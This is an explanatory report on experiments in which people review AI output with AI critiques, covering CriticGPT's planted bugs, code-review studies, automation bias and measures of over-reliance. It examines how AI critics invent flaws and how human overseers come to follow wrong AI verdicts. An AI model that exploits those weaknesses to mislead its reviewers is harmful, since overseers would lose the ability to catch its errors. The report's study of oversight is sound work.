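Each summary in Saunders and colleagues' 2022 experiment answered a narrow question, such as where a story was set, about a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. For each question, a model wrote one answer, and a person wrote an honest answer and a misleading one with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Six reviewers worked on each question, so each of the three answers had one reviewer working alone and one with AI critiques.

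The reviewers listed as many criticisms as they could and rated the answer from 1 to 7. Those with help also saw up to eight critiques from the same model that wrote the model-generated answers. The critiques appeared with the model's helpfulness scores, highest first. Reviewers could click a critique to copy it into their own list.

The model had to critique even a perfect answer, so reviewers could learn only from the content of the critiques and from the scores.

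Reviewers with help criticised 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% for reviewers without it, and gave the answers a lower average rating (4.9 instead of 5.6). Most of the criticisms from reviewers with help started as the model's critiques, and reviewers edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. Reviewers with help reported more flaws of every severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. In an earlier trial, reviewers made 0.74 criticisms per answer without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. The number of flaws they reported therefore depended partly on how many critiques the researchers showed them.

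### What a planted flaw can settle

Because these figures could not distinguish valid criticisms from invalid ones, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading answers to describe the flaws they had planted. The writers then judged whether reviewers had found those flaws and whether each criticism was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with critiques |
|---|---|---|
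| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Critiques probably did help reviewers find more of the planted flaws, although a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 to 32 percentage points. The last row is calculated from the two above it. Reviewers without critiques made 0.62 valid criticisms per summary, which was 73% of their total, so they made about 0.85 criticisms per summary, 0.23 of them invalid. The same calculation for reviewers with critiques gives 0.39 invalid criticisms. Invalid criticisms rose by about 70% and valid ones by about 55%, even though the share that were valid barely changed.

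About two thirds of the extra criticisms were valid, nearly the same share as among the criticisms that reviewers made alone. This suggests that reviewers learned something from the critiques. If the critiques had only encouraged them to write down objections they would otherwise have thought too doubtful, a smaller share of the extra criticisms should have been valid.

However, all of these summaries had a flaw. A reviewer who accepted all eight critiques without reading them would find the planted flaw whenever the model had found it, but would also object to every sound summary. The experiment had no summaries that anyone had established to be sound. The honest answers came closest, and reviewers made more criticisms of those too when they had help, but nobody had checked which answers deserved criticism.

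In another test, Saunders and colleagues used the model's scores, without any reviewers, to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading. One method generated several critiques of each summary and rejected the summary with the most helpful-looking critique. However many critiques the model generated, this never worked as well as asking the model directly whether each summary had flaws, possibly because a model that generates enough critiques can come up with a convincing one even for a good summary.

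### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues planted flaws in a more demanding way for CriticGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They then ran an AI critic on the code three times. If the critic found the bug every time, they were supposed to make it harder to find. The same contractors later rated critiques of the altered code, and those ratings helped train CriticGPT.

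The contractors also reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

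To test people and CriticGPT together, the researchers pre-filled contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept or deleted comments, but added new ones less often. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), said that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures preference, not accuracy. In about 60% of comparisons, a second contractor preferred a critique written with CriticGPT's help to one by a person working alone. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to a person's in about 63% of comparisons, so by this measure adding a person to CriticGPT brought no detectable improvement.

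### Catching bugs and inventing them

Longer critiques are more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a system that generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each on predicted quality, plus a bonus for every problem it pointed out. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, so raising it increased the number of both real and invented bugs reported, much as lowering a reviewer's cutoff for flagging problems would.

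Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better than any point on that curve. A hypothetical example shows how a team could beat the curve. A critic's long critiques catch the real bug in 80% of programs and include an invented bug in 50%, while its short critiques catch 65% and include an invented bug in 30%. A contractor starts with the long critiques and deletes half of the invented bugs but only one in 16 of the real ones. The team then catches 75% of the real bugs and includes an invented bug in 25% of programs, beating the short critiques on both measures.

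Deleting comments at random would not have this effect, because it would remove comments about real and invented bugs at the same rate. The contractors could evidently tell real bugs from invented ones to some extent, probably because they could run the code or look things up. This is some of the best evidence in the study that people can judge an AI's objections.

But the comparison is between the teams and the critic. Compared with contractors working alone, the teams wrote more comprehensive critiques but also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Both changes could occur because reviewers became more willing to object, so this result doesn't show whether they judged better. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

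All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the researchers did not measure how often the teams would have faulted a correct program. The count of invented bugs is also less certain than the count of planted bugs caught, because contractors agreed much less about whether a critique had invented a problem than about whether it had mentioned the planted bug.

### Answers already rated "flawless"

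McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to "flawless" answers only 6% of the time.

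The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had already faulted, while the test behind the 6% apparently did not select answers this way. The two figures therefore don't show that critiques made contractors four times as likely to notice a flaw. If the critic had faulted one answer in four, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of all the "flawless" answers, the same share that contractors marked down without AI.

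Much of the difference could come simply from which answers the critic faults. Suppose contractors working alone would mark down 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers, and the critic faults 25 of the 100, including 5 of those 6. Contractors would then mark down 5 of the 25, or 20%, without reading any critiques. In that case, the critic would be useful mainly for choosing which answers to check again. To measure the effect of the critiques, the researchers would have had to show some contractors the same faulted answers without the critiques.

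### When people had to choose between two answers

Asking reviewers to choose between two answers tests more directly whether they can tell better answers from worse ones. A reviewer who has only become readier to object will object to both, which doesn't help them choose. Both OpenAI teams ran such a test and reported it in an appendix.

Before their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries. They used the judgements of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved the choices significantly, but those written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers abandoned the test because detecting an effect required so much labelling.

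The answer key may have hidden some of the benefit of the model's critiques. If a critique pointed out a real flaw that the five unaided people had missed, a reviewer who took it into account would be marked wrong. But human critiques did improve reviewers' scores on the same key, so the model's critiques were probably less useful than human ones. In a separate comparison, Saunders and colleagues found that people rated the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones.

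In the post *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former member of OpenAI's alignment team called the work probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output. They also argued that the clearest test is whether critiques make people's evaluations faster and more accurate, and noted that the effects on that test were small.

McAleese and colleagues could check reviewers' answers more reliably, because they used programming problems with automatic tests. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution. The critiques had a small positive effect, but it was not statistically significant.

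Three features of this test made it hard for the critiques to help. The contractors could not run the code, so they had few ways to check the critic's claims. The critic was an early version that lacked the search for better critiques. The researchers had also generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in those either. In the tests best suited to detecting an improvement in reviewers' ability to tell good work from bad, neither team found a clear one, though these two results don't prove that critiques have no effect on that ability.

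### A ready-made review for professional developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience to review short Java or Python programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code and inaccurate documentation to logic errors.

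The experiment produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked alone. In the second, they started with a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the third, they started with a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

| | Working alone | With ChatGPT's review | With a perfect review |
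|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from that review (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more issues per program but did not find more of the planted ones. The additional issues were also less serious. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues people found alone averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6.

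ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those and searched as well as they did alone, and if ChatGPT and the developers had found issues independently, the final reviews should have contained about 70%. They contained fewer, perhaps because ChatGPT found mostly the issues that developers would have found anyway, or because developers searched less after reading its review.

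Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation. Developers given ChatGPT's review added 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 they found alone. But ChatGPT had probably already listed some of the other three, so the drop does not rule out the first explanation.

The experiment was also small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from half the odds to twice the odds. If developers working alone find 50% of planted issues, they could find anywhere from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's review.

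Developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's issues. This could mean that most of the issues were valid, or that developers accepted them too easily. Developers were also right to keep all the comments in the perfect review, but that doesn't show they checked them, since a developer who accepted everything would have done the same. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those working alone, which suggests that they did some checking. This extra time may also explain why even a perfect review didn't make the work faster.

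Every program contained at least one planted issue, so the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT's review would lead developers to reject good code. The experiment remains a standard reference. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI agents that review code, cited it as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

### Reviewers who all look in the same places

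An AI review also affected where Tufano and colleagues' developers looked. Those given ChatGPT's review each commented on about as many lines as those working alone, but they tended to choose the same lines as one another. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, those with ChatGPT's review on 371, and those with the perfect review on 407.

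This narrowing matters most when several people review the same code. In one Java program, three developers working without ChatGPT's review raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned. Three developers who had the review raised three such issues. A second reviewer adds less when both start from the same list of issues, even if each does as well as before.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI review only after they have finished their own. Radiologists were supposed to follow the same order with early computer-aided detection software for mammograms. The theoretical paper *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* proposes that scientific journals give the AI's assessment to only one of two reviewers, because if both see it, they may copy its errors and share its blind spots.

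*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have brought the ratings closer together, but four people are too few to show this, and the two groups worked under different procedures.

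Using several AI reviewers may not restore much variety. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the issues they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could still broaden the range of issues it raises.

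### How newer critics handle the trade-off

Newer critics are much more capable than CriticGPT, but their designers still have to decide how readily they should object. Maja Trębacz, who helped to create CriticGPT, returned to the question with colleagues at OpenAI in 2025. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they trained a code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They value a comment as

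P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth showing if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance that the comment is correct:

minimum P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. If catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If catching the bug saves 20 minutes, the chance must be at least 50%. If it saves only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be correct.

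Trębacz and colleagues think that a critic used in training can be more sensitive than one that assists developers, because no developer has to check each problem it flags. But a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious. They therefore treat building the two kinds of critic as separate tasks.

Some changes improve a critic's ability to tell real flaws from false ones. When Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, found large differences between critics. Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for individual human reviews, and at least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented. CycleReviewer found fewer critical flaws, and at least 16.2% of the flaws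 it reported were invented. Because CycleReviewer did worse on both measures, a different cutoff for reporting flaws can't explain the gap.

Kim and colleagues found that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Without that limit, the AI reviewers might have made many more weak objections, since exaggerating minor issues was one of their main failings.

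### Finding work that is really sound

Researchers need error-free work to measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of eight AI models as reviewers of scientific code, using 47 changes with planted defects and 69 without. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the other changes.

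The researchers chose the model that caught 46 defects, although it also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect. With the usual correction for extreme rates, its d' is about 1.7. At least one other model rejected none of those 69 changes, and even if it caught only 31 defects, its d' would be at least 2.8. So the chosen model caught the most defects because it rejected so readily, not because it discriminated best. It could still be a reasonable choice, since a false rejection only leads to another round of review, while a missed defect could spoil the research.

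But most of the objections to changes without a planted defect pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so counting them all as false alarms would underestimate how well the model distinguishes flawed code from sound code. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in scientific papers but does not measure false alarms, because when an AI reviewer criticises a passage without a planted error, the researchers cannot tell whether it has invented a problem or found one that was already there.

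Researchers can also mislabel code that comes with tests. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study of AI code reviewers and found that part of its checking code had never run the tests meant to show which programs worked. When Farrag's reviewers had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% with corrected labels. Many of the apparent false alarms therefore seem to have been objections to programs with real bugs.

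Farrag also found that AI reviewers were more likely to reject programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. When they gave only a verdict, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of programs, measured against corrected labels. Asking an AI for a critique can therefore lower its threshold for rejecting code before any person sees the result. But the critique may be more useful than a verdict alone, because it gives a developer a fix to check. When the AI correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

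### Newer experiments with people

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of warning people about errors in AI-written text. Twelve people read AI answers about the documents of fictional companies and took a three-question multiple-choice quiz on each answer. Many answers contained a claim that the documents contradicted or didn't support. The participants could consult the documents, but had only five minutes for each answer and its quiz.

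| What participants saw | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| A different colour for each kind of error | 87.5% |
| Colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Each question had one correct option, so participants could not score better just by being more suspicious. The highlights must have helped them find the right information. But the AI that chose the sentences was unusually reliable, highlighting all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 others. When the researchers reversed its labels in a further test, accuracy was lower.

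The written explanations had no measurable benefit, although the study was too small to rule one out. Participants still tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues similarly found that adding supporting quotes to their critiques saved reviewers a little under a minute but had no effect on the number of flaws they found.

In the 2025 study *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred to start with the AI review, though Tufano and colleagues advise against that order. The study collected developers' opinions of the tools and did not test whether they caught more defects, so their preference does not show that starting with the AI review made them more accurate.

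*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether people can judge an AI that is better than they are at a task. Participants answered exam questions, critiqued an AI's answers, or critiqued the AI's critiques. They were less accurate than the AI when they answered the questions. But in one mathematics test, people who critiqued the AI's answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56% of the time, compared with 46% for the AI's answers.

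These figures are encouraging, but they don't separate catching wrong answers from leaving right ones alone. The AI in that test was also wrong more often than right. People who check facts with an AI's help often use one that is usually right, and Recchia and colleagues found it hard to help people judge such an AI.

### Which studies measured what

In the table below, a false alarm is an objection to work without a known flaw. Reporting a nonexistent bug in a program that also contains a real one does not count as a false alarm. The only two tests that measured hits and false alarms separately used only AI reviewers.

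| Study | Who judged the work | Hits on known flaws | False alarms on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | People with critiques | Yes | No |
| Saunders and colleagues, choice of summary | People with critiques | Combined in one score | Combined in one score |
| McAleese and colleagues, code with known bugs | People with critiques | Yes | No |
| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | People with critiques | No | No |
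| McAleese and colleagues, choice of program | People with critiques | Combined in one score | Combined in one score |
| Tufano and colleagues | People with an AI review | Yes | No |
| *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* | People with an AI review | No | No |
| *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* | People judging AI answers and critiques | Combined in one score | Combined in one score |
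| Kamei and colleagues | People with highlights | Combined in one score | Combined in one score |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | AI alone | Yes | No |
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* | AI alone | Yes | Yes |
| Farrag | AI alone | Yes | Yes |

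## What happens to reviewers when the AI is wrong

Most experiments with AI critiques group the reviewed work by whether it is flawed. Studies of reliance instead group it by whether the AI judged it correctly. This can show whether the same help improves reviewers' decisions when the AI is right and worsens them when it is wrong, a pattern that an average would hide.

### Why people follow wrong advice

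Reviewers follow the AI when it is wrong partly because checking takes effort. Suppose an AI judges 95% of answers correctly and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one of its verdicts. If a check exposes half of the AI's mistakes, and each missed mistake causes three hours of later work, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 180 = 4.5 minutes, less than the ten minutes it takes. It is then sensible for the reviewer to stop checking, even though they will accept all of the AI's mistakes.

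The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that researchers used to link the bias to multitasking. It also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to check. Some studies report that people rely on AI more under time pressure, while others report that they rely on it less.

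*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. A mark on a program or a mammogram draws the reviewer to one place, which leaves less time for the rest. The reviewer may then miss a flaw elsewhere, even if they check the marked place carefully.

A written critique can also persuade reviewers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. But according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations have reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone.

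Commission errors add false alarms and omission errors add misses, so over-reliance on the AI can shift reviewers' criterion toward flagging more or flagging less, depending on which mistakes the AI makes more often.

### Copying the AI without flagging more

Copying an AI's verdicts doesn't necessarily change a reviewer's criterion, the threshold for flagging an answer. In the hypothetical example below, a reviewer judges 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, first alone and then by copying an AI's verdicts.

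| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Total flags | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70 | 30 | 100 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Copying a good AI | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Copying a poor AI | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.51 | 0 |

The reviewer who copies the AI misjudges every answer the AI misjudges, including those the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. The total number of flags stays the same because the AI invents as many flaws as it misses, so counting flags alone would show no effect of the AI.

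A shift in the criterion alone can also look like over-reliance. In case A of the earlier worked example, the reviewer's hit rate rises from 60% to 78% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 37%. Suppose the critiques only make this reviewer stricter, and the reviewer ignores what the AI says about any particular answer. Suppose also that the AI flags 95 of the 100 flawed answers and 35 of the 100 sound ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's.

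On the 160 answers the AI judges correctly, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 68% to 72%. On the 40 the AI gets wrong, accuracy falls from 78% to 65%. It falls because 35 of those 40 mistakes are false flags on sound work, and a stricter reviewer flags more sound work whether or not the AI flagged it. The reviewer hasn't relied on the AI's verdicts, even though such a drop is the usual sign of over-reliance.

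Researchers can tell whether reviewers are copying the AI or becoming stricter by looking separately at the sound answers the AI wrongly flagged and the flawed answers it passed. A reviewer who copies the AI flags more of the sound answers and fewer of the flawed ones, while a stricter reviewer flags more of both.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the reviewer's accuracy on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong, each compared with unaided accuracy.

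Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that even this measure mixes reliance with coincidence. A reviewer who agrees with a correct AI may have reached the same answer anyway. They therefore have people decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. They leave out the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence there. Two rates cover the rest:

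relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a person who always ignores it gets the reverse. Someone who judged the advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

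Researchers need to measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a change in one often comes with a change in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more of the right advice when explanations included examples than when explanations were based on features. But people who saw examples also rejected less of the wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

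A score that combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the combined score, even if they are no better at judging its advice.

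These rates may also understate how much people rely on an AI when they see its answer before giving their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer first is itself a proposed remedy for over-reliance.

### Advice-taking as signal detection

Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to how people respond to AI advice. When a person and an AI disagree, taking right advice counts as a hit and taking wrong advice as a false alarm. In yes-or-no tasks, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus relative self-reliance. The usual formulas then give d', which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and c, which is positive for people reluctant to take advice.

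This d' measures how well a reviewer judges the AI, so it differs from the d' for telling flawed work from sound work. A reviewer could judge the AI badly and still judge code or summaries well.

In their ten datasets, people took only 34% of the right advice that contradicted them but resisted 80% of the wrong advice. Those averages imply a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people were slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong and turned most of it down. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public, both groups also rejected right advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public.

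Berger and colleagues then calculate the accuracy of the final decisions:

accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

Here pH is the person's own accuracy, pAI is the AI's accuracy, HR is the share of correct opposing advice the person takes, and FAR is the share of incorrect opposing advice they take. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and the third where the person is wrong and takes right advice. The formula assumes that the person and the AI err independently and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

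For example, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time might work with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| How the reviewer treats opposing advice | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of it | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Like the average person in Berger's datasets | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Judges advice equally well, but without the reluctance | 59% | 41% | 78.2% |
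| Takes all of it | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Judges advice better (d' = 1), without the reluctance | 69% | 31% | 82.3% |

This reviewer is less accurate because they are as reluctant to trust the AI as the average person, but encouraging more trust would do little more than bring their accuracy up to the AI's. If their ability to tell good advice from bad stays at a d' of 0.43, even the ideal level of trust gives an accuracy of only 80.4%. To add much to a good AI, the reviewer has to get better at recognizing its mistakes.

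### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help make people better at this. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to users. For each sentence, three trained raters judged whether it was accurate, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters recruited online judged 75.1% correctly when working alone.

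On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. A company that let the AI decide the rest would want people to judge these sentences, so the researchers used them to compare ways of helping the raters.

They formed ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

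- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotes.
- Six saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence.
- One saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

Everyone with help also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

The table compares three of the groups. Jain and colleagues did not report the last group's accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but their other figures imply about 45%. Because every sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, agreement with the AI can serve as the scored response in the last two columns. A higher d' means raters were better at agreeing with the AI only when it was right, and a lower c means they agreed with it more often in general.

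| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | d' for agreement | c for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Quotes helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but hurt them a lot when it was wrong. By the rough calculation in the last two columns, the quotes mostly improved raters' discrimination, while the reasoning and verdicts mostly made them agree with the AI more. These d' values include sentences on which the rater would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they are not comparable with the 0.43 from Berger's datasets.

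Two other groups, raters who saw only search results and raters who saw the debate, did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored what they saw. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also relied too much on the AI. Those who saw only a verdict did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but not significantly.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is well established, with a p-value below 0.001. The benefit of quotes is less certain. The overall gain had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, which gave them nine chances to find a gain by luck. The group with quotes also wasn't significantly more accurate than most of the groups that saw reasoning or verdicts.

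The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points, compared with no help, on sentences the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 points on sentences it got wrong. On the 280 hard sentences, these effects nearly cancelled out. If they were the same size across all 1,918 sentences, accuracy would rise by about 11 points, because the AI was right about most of them. A developer who tested the tool on ordinary sentences might therefore choose the version that misleads people most when the AI is wrong.

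### Money, practice and the limits of quotes

Raters in these experiments don't seem to have over-relied on the AI to save effort. Every form of help made them slower. The researchers offered some raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for being right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Perhaps they read the reasoning carefully and found it convincing.

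Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Raters without help were now right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters quotes no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help.

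This makes sense if practised raters can find good evidence themselves. They have less to gain from the AI's quotes, and they lose more by following it because they are now much better than the AI on these sentences. A company that tests an AI assistant on new staff could misjudge how it will affect the same people a few months later.

Practice also makes the study's best result harder to interpret. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters with quotes decided the rest. It was 89.3% when unaided raters decided the rest, and 87.7% for the AI alone. The raters with quotes worked in a later round that was open to people from the earlier ones, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to these raters' high accuracy.

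The experiments also answer only part of this report's question. Jain and colleagues report how often raters were right, but not how often they rejected accurate sentences and how often they rejected inaccurate ones. The quotes could have changed how readily raters called a sentence inaccurate, as well as how well they could tell which sentences were.

### A broader set of tasks

Rishub Jain also led a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which covered a wider range of material, with 1,886 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of people working alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so people had little room to improve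 on the AI's answers.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 on those it got wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it isn't by the stricter measure in the fact-checking experiments, because people did no worse with the AI's help on the questions the AI got wrong. The test also had only 122 questions, so the gains amount to about eight more correct answers out of 46 and four out of 76. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

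Participants' behaviour is better evidence of a problem. They tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious tasks, some relied on a suggestion instead of checking it. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text.

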